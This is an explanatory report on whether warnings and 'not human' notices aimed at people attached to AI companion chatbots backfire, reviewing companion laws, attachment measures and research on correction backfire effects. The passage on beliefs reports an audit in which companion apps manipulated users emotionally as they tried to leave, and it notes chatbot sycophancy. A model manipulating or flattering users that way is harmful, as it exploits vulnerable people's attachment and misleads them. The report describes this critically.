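# Do warnings about AI companions backfire on users who are attached to them?

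## What counts as a warning, an attached user and a backfire?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. People use Replika and Character.AI in roughly this way, and plenty of people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purposes. Since 2025, lawmakers, health bodies and the companies have used messages to tell these users that a chatbot is not a person, that they should take a break, or that relying on a chatbot can hurt them. Some researchers think these messages could also do harm. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, said in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026) that reminders might deepen attachment or sadden people who have nobody else to talk to.

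Warnings about AI companions probably don't often backfire on people who are attached to their chatbot, if a backfire means leaving people further from the message's aim than they would have been without it. Research on corrections and health warnings has mostly found modest effects in the intended direction, or none, and the messages irritate people more often than they push them the opposite way. But most of that research studied people with no particular bond to what the message was about. There is little direct evidence on users who would grieve for their chatbot, and for them distress is a more credible worry than increased use.

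### Attachment and heavy use

In this report, an attached user is someone who turns to a chatbot for closeness or comfort and would be distressed to lose it. This is a shorter definition than the one in attachment theory, which first described infants and their caregivers and was later extended to partners, pets and celebrities. The theory has four standard markers. People stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), grieve or pine when it goes (separation distress), turn to it when upset (safe haven), and get the confidence to do other things from its support (secure base). De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

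Attachment is different from heavy use. A programmer who uses ChatGPT eight hours a day may feel nothing when the company replaces the model, while a widower who talks to Replika for ten minutes before bed may be devastated. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users rated their companion closer to them than anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about, though less than that of a pet. ChatGPT users rated the assistant below every human relationship they had.

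Researchers measure attachment mostly by questionnaire. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) uses statements such as "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI", along with reversed ones about feeling no distress if the contact stopped. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, one item was about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset when unable to use AI chatbots. The "dependent" participants typically scored 2 out of 4 on it and the others 1. On average, even the dependent group disagreed with the items on the dependence scale, so "dependent" can mean that someone disagrees less firmly than other people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a behavioural test. At the end of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut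 down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. This comes closer to measuring how people react to separation, although participants could also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

Measures of use look simpler, but they can inadvertently measure attachment too. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored intensity of use with a scale adapted from one for Facebook. The original scale includes questions about time on the site and about whether the user would be sorry if it shut down. The second is nearly a question about separation distress.

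Estimates of how common attachment is depend on how researchers measure it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, and 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifier counted as companionship, though some of these conversations were role-play. Among American teenagers, a 2025 Common Sense Media survey cited by De Freitas found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 13% used one daily and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The figure we need is the number of people who would be distressed to lose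 their chatbot, and none of these estimates provides it.

A study also can't identify attached users by screening out those with practical reasons for using AI. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who talk to AI socially into five groups, ranging from those who treat it as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. They found that practical motives and companionship went together. Three quarters of the sample named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, and average use was not extreme, at about 5.5 hours a week.

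### The messages in circulation

Most of the new legal duties concern non-human reminders, which are notices telling the user that the chatbot is an AI. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the notice to state only that the user is "not communicating with a human". A longer notice in a separate bill, also published by the New York State Senate, adds that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Higley's article attributes that line to the law, but the enacted section does not contain it. The added line makes a claim about the chatbot's inner life, which goes beyond the undisputed fact that it is not human.

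The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires three messages. Users who would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human must get a notice that it is not. Users the company knows are minors must also get a recurring notice that repeats this and prompts them to take a break. The third message, which everyone must be able to see, is that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". It resembles a risk warning, which is a message that a chatbot or a way of using it can cause a stated harm, but it does not state the harm.

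Other states have followed, and twelve had passed companion laws by the start of September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ a good deal in how often the notice must appear and who must receive it (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). Washington's goes further than most by also requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from contradicting the notice, for instance by claiming to be human when a user asks (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

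Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission advises that one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually satisfy Article 50, but that periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" where users may form emotional attachments, and it gives AI companions as an example. It also worries about "banner blindness", where users stop seeing a notice that appears too often. The guidelines are not binding (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Transparency*, 2026).

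China's rules come closest to addressing attachment directly. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Just Security reports that providers must tell every user that they are talking to an AI, and must also build in warnings about overdependence and guidance on emotional boundaries.

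| Law | Who gets the recurring message | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | Every user | At the start (at most once a day), then at least every three hours | New York State Senate |
| California SB 243, since January 2026 | Known minors | At least every three hours | California Legislature |
| China, since July 2026 | Every user | Break reminder after two hours of continuous use | Just Security |
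| EU Article 50, since August 2026 | Users of AI companions and others at higher risk | "Periodic", with no fixed interval | European Commission |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Every user | At the start, then at least every three hours; hourly for minors | Gluck |

The laws of autumn 2026 rely more on product design. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections written for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). A company that skips the age checks may therefore treat attached adults as minors. New York followed in October with a law that bars twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

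Companies also send messages voluntarily. OpenAI added break prompts to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and Character.AI tells users to treat what its characters say as fiction. Health bodies mostly publish advisories, which reach people outside the chat, if at all. In its November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association told the public not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps for psychological treatment, and called for steps to prevent unhealthy dependence on them. An advisory like this has room for detailed reasons, whereas a banner in the middle of an intimate conversation has room for only a sentence.

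### What a message might try to change

A correction tells someone that a specific belief is false, so it matters which beliefs attached users hold and which of them are false. The belief that an AI companion is a person is plainly false, but few attached users seem to hold it. Campos-Castillo told Higley that, in several studies, people who felt connected to chatbots already knew the chatbots were not human, and Sahandi and Banks found deep companionship among users who did not credit the AI with a mind. New York's lawmakers had a somewhat different aim from correcting false beliefs. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), state assembly member Alex Bores granted that users know they are talking to an AI, but he argued that they start treating it as human anyway and that a reminder interrupts the process.

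The belief that "it loves me" is harder for a warning to address. Many researchers doubt that present chatbots feel anything, but there is no agreed test, so a message that flatly denies it takes a side in a dispute. A warning can instead describe how companion apps treat their users, which doesn't require a position on whether chatbots have feelings. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms in which every one used emotional manipulation as people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a general sample, these tactics kept people chatting longer. A warning can also include the fact that the company may change the companion overnight, as Replika did when it removed erotic role-play and many users reacted as though they had lost someone.

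The belief "It is private" is false in the sense that users may care about most, because companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality that covers conversations with a therapist, as Campos-Castillo notes. How much of a chat the company's staff can read, or reuse to train models, varies with the company and the settings. "It agrees because I am right" is a bad inference. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, agreeing with and flattering users even when the users are wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence. The user's opinion may still be right, so a careful correction would challenge only the inference.

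The remaining claim, "it does me no harm", is true for some people and false for others, and nobody can yet tell which applies to a given person.

### Evidence on harm and benefit

The best evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. In work that De Freitas summarises, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, students with a wellness-oriented companion improved on well-being compared with students who had no app. In a study of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. An experiment could not easily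 check that, but it is relevant to anyone writing a message meant to make people give up the app.

The evidence of harm covers longer periods but is weaker on cause. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (a standardised coefficient of −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25), and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided a lot. Heavier use in general went with higher well-being, which is another reason to distinguish use from attachment. But the survey measured people only once, and unhappy people may seek more company. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, followed the Reddit posts of Replika users for a year before and after they first posted in a Replika forum, and compared them with matched users who had not taken up companions.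 Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts rose, as did attention to other people and expressions of grief. However, the study measured change from the first forum post, not from first use of the app, and people may join a forum because something has gone wrong, including with the app itself. This evidence does not support a flat warning that AI companions harm their users. A warning that people who use chatbots mainly for company tend to report lower well-being, for reasons still unclear, would be accurate but probably less persuasive.

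### Defining a backfire

A message has backfired when the people who got it end up further from its aim than comparable people who did not. If warned users chat more in March than in February, the warning may have backfired, or all users may have chatted more. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations without an unwarned group.

Whether a warning has backfired also depends on its aim. Bores wanted to interrupt emotional attachment, while the aims in the European Commission's guidelines are informed decisions, well-calibrated trust and avoiding overreliance. A reminder that makes users both more aware that they are talking to a machine and fonder of it would backfire by Bores's standard but succeed by the standard of informed choice.

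Several disappointing outcomes are not backfires. A warning may have no effect, or it may annoy users without changing their behavior. It may also cause distress even when it works. A user may cut down as the warning asked and be miserable about it, which a record of minutes used would not show. Avoidance is harder to classify. Someone who dismisses the warning unread has, in effect, not received it. Someone who moves to another app with no warnings and fewer safeguards may be worse off, but a study that tracks only the first app would count the drop in use as a success. Studies therefore need to measure each of these outcomes separately.

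Averages can also hide a backfire among attached users. Suppose 100 users see a warning meant to reduce daily use and another 100 do not, with 20 attached users in each group.

| Average minutes a day | Unwarned | Warned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 other users | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 20 attached users | 120 | 135 | +15 |
| All 100 | 56 | 51 | −5 |

The overall effect is the weighted average of the two groups' effects, 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −5. A study could accurately report that the warning cut use by about 9%, even though attached users, who have the most at stake, used the chatbot an eighth more. To see this, researchers have to measure attachment before anyone gets the message, because a warning could change how people answer the attachment questions and therefore which group they are put in.

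They also need far more people than this. If daily use among attached users has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a 15-minute difference is an effect size (d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.25. With 20 attached users in each group, the standard error is about 19 minutes, so a 15-minute difference could easily arise by chance. A trial would need about 250 attached users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or 1,250 people in each group if one in five is attached.

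## Do corrections strengthen the beliefs they correct?

Corrections usually weaken the beliefs they target but seldom eliminate them. Researchers have struggled to reproduce the few well-known cases in which a belief grew stronger after a correction. The idea that corrections often backfire comes largely from one experiment about the Iraq war.

### The Iraq experiment

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported four experiments from autumn 2005 and spring 2006. Students read mock news articles containing a misleading claim by a politician, and some of them, chosen at random, also read a correction. Nyhan and Reifler put the corrections inside the articles because people normally encounter corrections in news stories that also quote the other side.

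Nyhan and Reifler expected the effect of the correction to depend on the reader's politics, and they wrote this as an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Correction + β₂ × Ideology + β₃ × Correction × Ideology + β₄ × Knowledge

Y is how strongly a reader agrees with the false claim, on a five-point scale. Correction is 1 for people who read the correction and 0 for everyone else, Ideology is a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and Knowledge measures political knowledge. The effect of the correction on a given reader is β₁ + β₃ × Ideology. A negative effect means the correction worked on people with that ideology, zero means they resisted it, and a positive effect means it backfired.

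*Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known of the experiments, which used a real quote from President Bush implying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. The correction came from the 2004 Duelfer Report, which concluded that Iraq had no such weapons. According to Washington Post figures quoted by Nyhan in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, 34% of conservatives who read only the quote thought that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction.

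Nyhan and Reifler's explanation was that people who read an unwelcome fact look for reasons to reject it, and if they search hard enough, they may end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. They still expected clear and plentiful evidence to persuade people eventually, and did not think that people simply believe whatever suits them.

The belief in the Iraq experiment was unusually easy to defend, though. Someone who thinks Saddam hid his weapons would expect investigators to find none, so a report that they found none hardly counts against the belief. Nyhan and Reifler classed it as a misperception because the best evidence was against it, but acknowledged that other researchers had treated it as an interpretation of the agreed fact that no weapons were found. Some beliefs about AI companions can be defended in the same way. A user who thinks their companion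 has feelings can take its denials as proof that the company trained it to deny them.

Nyhan and Reifler also failed to reproduce the result when they returned to the topic in 2006. That time, the correction moved conservatives in the intended direction. According to *Processing political misinformation*, they suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. Another possible explanation, based on their own theory, is that people give up a belief more readily once the press and the public treat it as discredited.

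Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfires on a much larger scale. In an early version of their work, reported by Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 issues and found one backfire, again about Iraq's weapons. It disappeared when they phrased the correction more simply. The final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), covered five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarised issues on which a backfire seemed most likely, and none of the corrections produced one.

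Nyhan accepted much of this. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he argued that later research and media coverage had exaggerated how general the original finding was, and that corrections typically make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Wood and Porter's result is strong evidence about political facts but weaker evidence about attached users. A conservative loses very little by accepting that a politician got a statistic wrong, but an attached user may lose their main source of comfort by accepting that their companion does not care about them. The attached user therefore has more reason to argue back, and none of the 52 issues put people in a comparable position.

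### Does repeating a myth spread it?

Researchers call the Iraq result a worldview backfire because it supposedly happens when a correction threatens someone's values. They have also proposed a familiarity backfire, which depends only on memory. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). A correction such as "vaccines do not cause autism" has to pair vaccines with autism. Weeks later, a reader might find the pairing familiar but forget the "not".

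If this were common, reminders that a chatbot is not human could backfire. New York's notice states that users are "not communicating with a human", and someone who chats all day will see it several times. Each time, the link between the chatbot and a human would become slightly more familiar.

The original evidence came from a study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Within half an hour, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they felt less favourable towards the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. The study was influential, although its investigators never published it. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues advised communicators to avoid mentioning a myth when correcting it. Lewandowsky later wrote on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World that his own experiments with the psychologist Ullrich Ecker had failed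 to find the effect.

Other teams also failed to find a backfire effect. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes a study by Cameron and colleagues that reused the flu flyer and measured people's knowledge a week later. Every version of the material reduced misconceptions. The flyer that repeated the myths worked best, and a version that gave only the facts worked worst. One possible reason is that people update a belief more easily when they see the false claim and its refutation side by side.

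Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick then tested the conditions in which familiarity should be most likely to make a correction backfire. They chose obscure claims, so that most people would first encounter them through the correction. They marked the false ones with only a red cross and the word "FALSE", which left little to remember, and waited a week before testing. The first of their three experiments found a small backfire effect, but the other two did not. Across all 1,718 participants, the evidence was substantially against a backfire effect.

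The best published evidence for a familiarity backfire was a 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues on childhood vaccines, with 120 participants. After a week, people who had read a list of myths and facts believed more strongly that vaccines cause side effects and autism than people who had read unrelated health leaflets, and they were less willing to vaccinate. The team found a similar pattern in 60 parents two years later. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the 2017 experiment with the same materials and 380 people in the United Kingdom. They asked seven questions about each outcome instead of one, and took some measurements before participants read anything. They also added a condition that listed the myths and labelled them as myths but gave no facts, which should have been the most likely to backfire.

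The list of myths and facts reduced misconceptions. None of the other materials increased them, either immediately or a week later. Those materials included frightening photographs of sick children, which had also backfired in the original experiment.

These findings probably apply fairly well to reminders that an AI companion isn't human, because the proposed mechanism is a general feature of memory and has little to do with how people feel about the topic.

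### How measurement error can look like a backfire

Backfires appear in one study and disappear in the next partly because a single rating is a noisy measure of what someone believes.

Suppose a correction lowers everyone's actual belief by exactly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. People do not use rating scales consistently, so each rating also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The change between the two ratings includes both errors, so its standard deviation is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12 points. A person will seem to believe more after the correction whenever the errors raise their score by more than 1 point, which is 1 ÷ 2.12 = 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens to about 32% of people, even though the correction worked on everyone.

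If researchers ask five questions and average the answers, the error in each average shrinks to 1.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.67 points. The standard deviation of the change falls to 0.95, and the share of people who seem to believe more falls to about 15%. These figures assume the five errors are unrelated. Someone in a bad mood may answer all five questions more negatively, which would make the improvement smaller.

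| Who seems to believe more afterwards? | No correction | Correction lowers true belief by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One question, any increase | 50% | 32% |
| One question, increase of 2 points or more | 17% | 8% |
| Average of five questions, any increase | 50% | 15% |

More people would have moved that way without the correction, so a researcher who saw only the 32% might wrongly conclude that it had backfired on a third of the participants.

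Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found this pattern in real data. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated a mix of 21 false and 21 true claims. Some false claims were important, such as one about the cause of the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as that Marmite is mostly meat. One group read a short explanation of why each false claim was wrong, while the other only gave ratings. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

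The researchers counted an apparent backfire whenever someone's belief rose by 2 points or more. In the first experiment, this happened in 12.7% of cases with a correction and 24.0% without. In the second, the rates were about 14% and 25% (the article prints them in reverse order, contradicting its own description of the result). None of the 21 claims showed a significantly higher rate with a correction than without.

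The backfire rate ranged from about 5% to 32% across claims in the first experiment. It was highest for claims with low test-retest reliability, meaning that people who received no correction answered inconsistently when asked twice. The correlation between reliability and the backfire rate was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Corrections were no more likely to backfire for claims that participants considered important or had believed strongly. In 31 earlier studies that Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed, half of the measures consisted of a single question, but those measures accounted for 81% of the reported backfires.

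Errors in individual answers cannot fully explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler compared groups, and random errors tend to cancel out in a group. But they cancel poorly in a small group, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that worldview backfires have appeared only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. A study might have 25 conservatives in each group, with a standard deviation of 3 points between people. Even if the correction truly lowered belief by half a point, the corrected conservatives would have the higher average about 28% of the time by chance. Few of these differences would be statistically significant, but a researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find one that is.

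A study that asks chatbot users one question about closeness before and after a warning will therefore find many who seem to have become more attached, even if the warning worked on all of them. Some backfires among attached users could still be real. Swire-Thompson and colleagues recruited ordinary online participants and compared claims with one another, so their results can't show how a person reacts when a correction threatens something central to their life. They list strength of identity and acute threat among the explanations that still need testing.

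### The dispute over corrections of scientific claims

In a much-cited 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania combined the results of earlier studies. They concluded that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation "were, on average, not successful".

Chan and Albarracín's estimate circulates as both d = 0.19 and d = 0.11 because they later corrected it. Simmons (2025) explains in *Meaningless Means #4* that they had found mistakes in the coding of some effect sizes, and Chan and Albarracín confirm that they recalculated the figures and submitted a correction. The original estimate of 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43) came from 74 studies and 205 effect sizes. Critics quoted it in their preprint, *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*. By the time Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) published the critique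 in a journal under the same title, the estimate had become 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26), from 75 studies and 245 effect sizes. Both intervals include zero, so Chan and Albarracín kept their conclusion.

The critics' objection would apply to either number. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 30 out of 100 if they have never heard it, 70 if they hear it, and 50 if they hear it followed by a correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points, which is the correction effect. Belief is still 20 points higher than if nobody had made the claim, which is the persistence effect. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence effects a negative sign and combined them with correction effects, so this experiment would contribute +20 and −20, which average to zero.

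Butler and colleagues call this inappropriate pooling. Simmons compares it to taking a dieter who wanted to lose 10 pounds and lost 5, averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 not lost, and concluding that the diet did nothing. When Chan and Albarracín analyse the two kinds of effect separately, corrections do reduce belief (d = 0.39, interval 0.28 to 0.50), and the figure for persistence is −0.34. Simmons gets slightly larger effects, 0.48 and −0.39, from the same data with a different statistical model.

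Chan and Albarracín (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, defend the pooling. They say that they used "debunking" to mean removing a false belief, not just reducing it, and that they never claimed corrections had no effect. Only 28% of the experiments measured both correction and persistence, so pooling let them use more of the data. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish corrections that fail, while researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little belief persists. Because these biases run in opposite directions, combining the two sets of results may partly cancel them out.

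The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have read the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 citing papers used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 and agreed about only six. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original data and code and reproduced the main results, although they found some discrepancies in further checks. Their work supports the calculation but doesn't settle whether it makes sense to pool the results.

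Butler and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether corrections work. The pooled number is also a poor guide to backfires. Chan and Albarracín write that a negative value would indicate a backfire, but a correction that works can also produce one. In the example above, if corrected people had rated the claim at 60, the correction would have lowered belief by 10 points and left 30 in place, and the average would still be −10.

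For attached users, the separate correction effect is the more relevant figure because it measures how far a message can move people from beliefs they already hold. The estimate of 0.39 is probably somewhat too high, given the signs that failed corrections go unpublished, and it may be especially high for this group. In *Debunking* (2017), an earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracín and two colleagues, corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false claim. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year has had plenty of time to come up with reasons to believe it cares about them.

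### Corrections from distrusted sources

A more credible exception occurs when people distrust whoever issues the correction. The evidence comes from research on standalone corrections, which deny a claim the audience has never heard. Autry and Duarte reported in 2021 that readers told that a car "was not blue" were more likely to rely on the idea of a blue car than readers who saw no mention of its colour. The effect was no longer significant in their second experiment, which used a wider range of stories.

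In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) followed this up with three experiments on 1,156 people. Participants read short invented news reports. One was about a footballer who would miss an important match, and in some versions an official said the reason was not a failed drug test, though nobody had suggested it was. In the first experiment, readers answered questions in their own words, and such denials did not significantly increase how often they blamed the denied cause. The second experiment used rating scales and tested some people after a week, and also found no backfire.

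For the third experiment, the researchers chose stories based on how sceptical people in a pilot study had been of the denial in each one. In the high-scepticism stories, a city spokesperson denied that the cost of a stadium had caused a budget deficit, and the footballer's agent denied the failed drug test. The low-scepticism stories were about a house fire and a car crash. Participants answered some questions in their own words and others on rating scales.

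Denials from distrusted sources made people more likely to blame the denied cause in their written answers, but made no significant difference on the rating scales (d = 0.06). On the same scales, denials in the low-scepticism stories reduced belief (d = 0.47).

The written answers may exaggerate the effect. Hardly anyone who has read nothing about a drug test will mention one, so the average score starts near zero and can only rise. But some people clearly did treat a denial as evidence for the claim it denied. One concluded from the city's denial that the deficit was "probably due to the sports arena". There were also only two stories at each level of scepticism, and the stories differed in other ways, so the result suggests but does not establish that distrust can cause a backfire. Prike and colleagues add that such a reaction can be rational, since a self-serving denial is weak evidence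 and may draw attention to a possibility the reader had not considered.

This exception could matter for attached users. If Replika, which has already changed its companions overnight, announced that it had no plans to do so again, some users would probably start to worry that it was planning another change. A distrusted company could also make users suspect that staff read private chats by denying it.

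A company that warns people about its own product seems to be acting against its interests. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from an unlikely source, such as Republicans debunking rumours about health care. Other evidence on whether the source matters is mixed. *Processing political misinformation* found that the source of a correction mattered less than the researchers had expected, but *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. Users who know that the law requires a notice may also give the company no credit for displaying it.

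### How long corrections last, and whether behaviour follows

The effect of a correction fades as people forget it. In the second experiment by Prike and colleagues, correcting a false claim that people had read had a large effect when they answered questions straight away (d = 0.89), but less than half that effect when they answered a week later (d = 0.39). When the correction was people's only contact with the claim, the effect fell from d = 0.48 to almost nothing.

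When a correction's effect fades, it can also look like a backfire. If belief falls from 7 to 4 after a correction and is back at 6 a month later, a researcher who compares only the last two measurements will see a rise. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson point out that many of the familiarity backfires reported in studies were only this kind of return towards the starting point.

Some corrections last longer. In the experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people still believed the false claims much less three weeks after the correction than the uncorrected group had at the outset (d of about 1.2). These corrections gave two or three sentences of explanation and named a reputable source, whereas Prike and colleagues used bare denials. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the explanations made the corrections last, but other research has found that detail helps people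 remember a correction. A notice inside a chat has little room for detail. Lawmakers can make up for forgetting by requiring the notice to reappear, as New York does, but the European Commission worries that users will stop noticing a repeated notice.

Even a lasting change in belief may not change what people do. Chan and Albarracín warn that a small reduction in a false belief may be too little to shift attitudes or behaviour. Nyhan and Reifler describe several earlier experiments in which facts failed to change opinions. In one, Illinois residents who were given accurate facts about welfare during a telephone survey kept the same views on welfare policy. In another, correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants in the United States had little effect on their attitudes to immigration. Blunter corrections sometimes did better. Students changed their opinions when researchers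 asked them how much of the national budget went on welfare and then immediately told them the true figure.

Most attached users seem to know already that their companion is not human. Reminding them gives them no new information, so based on the research on corrections, we would expect it to mostly do nothing. They could also accept that the companion is sycophantic and still want its company. A correction about privacy looks more promising, because users who learn that staff may be able to read their chats can stop sharing medical details without giving up the companion.

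## When does evidence of harm make people defend an identity?

Evidence of harm seems to make some people defend an activity they enjoy and do often. In two experiments on violent video games, the most frequent players became more inclined to believe that the games reduce aggression after reading evidence that they increase it. These players resemble attached users more closely than the participants in Wood and Porter's political experiments do. But the reversal may involve a fairly small number of players, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone played more afterwards.

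### Identity or distrust?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people give evidence more or less weight depending on whether it fits the beliefs of groups that matter to them. He calls this identity-protective cognition. Most of the research concerns politics, but the idea isn't limited to politics. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by ideology. It uses political outlook as a rough guide to the closer groups they do care about.

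A rival explanation is that people discount sources they distrust, which can be reasonable. Suppose two readers think there is a 70% chance that a researcher is reliable. A reliable researcher reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports harm half the time, whatever the truth is. One reader has never played violent games and thinks there is a 50% chance that they cause aggression. The other has played them for years without trouble and puts the chance at 10%. Both read the researcher's report that the games cause aggression.

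The chance of a report of harm is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the games are harmful, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if they are harmless. By Bayes' rule, the player's belief that the games are harmful rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.85) ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 39%.

| | Non-player | Player |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the games cause aggression, before | 50% | 10% |
| Belief that the games cause aggression, after | 85% | 39% |
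| Trust in the researcher, before | 70% | 70% |
| Trust in the researcher, after | 70% | 32% |

The player now thinks much less of the researcher and may look defensive, although nothing in the example involves protecting an identity. Yet the player is still more convinced than before that the games are harmful. Distrust alone would make the player less convinced only if they thought researchers were more likely to report harm when the games are harmless than when they are harmful, which is an odd thing to believe. Becoming less convinced is therefore better evidence of defensiveness than not changing one's mind.

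Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments often can't separate the effect of identity from that of prior beliefs. In one common design, everyone reads about the same study methods, but the researchers vary the conclusion. If Democrats prefer one version and Republicans the other, identity may be responsible, but the two groups probably also started with different beliefs, which could explain the result.

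*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a design by Michael Thaler that avoids this problem. Thaler asked people for a guess that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. He then gave them a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and asked how much they trusted the message. Since they had considered both directions equally likely, the direction gave no evidence of whether the message was reliable. They still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs the way they wanted. Researchers could test gamers in the same way by asking them to guess how much violent games raise aggression and then telling them that the true figure is higher or lower.

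Little and Nunnari instead tested for bias by varying the order of information. Someone who only wants the truth should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. In their first experiment, Americans read about ballot propositions and learned which party's supporters backed them, either before or after seeing the arguments for and against. The order made no difference, so knowing their party's position did not seem to distort how people judged the arguments.

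In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. The gap grew to nearly 12% when they learned their side before reading it. If this carries over to AI companions, a private on-screen notice should provoke less defensiveness than a news story that users go on to argue about.

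### How well Kahan's findings have replicated

In Kahan's best-known evidence, he and his colleagues showed people a table of invented results about gun control in which the obvious reading was wrong. For example, crime might fall in 200 cities with a gun ban and rise in 100, but fall in 90 cities without a ban and rise in 20. The ban looks successful because 200 is the biggest number, but crime fell in 67% of the cities with a ban and 82% of those without. People who were good with numbers were usually better at interpreting the table, but they lost this advantage when the right answer went against their politics. Kahan concluded that people use their reasoning skills to defend their side.

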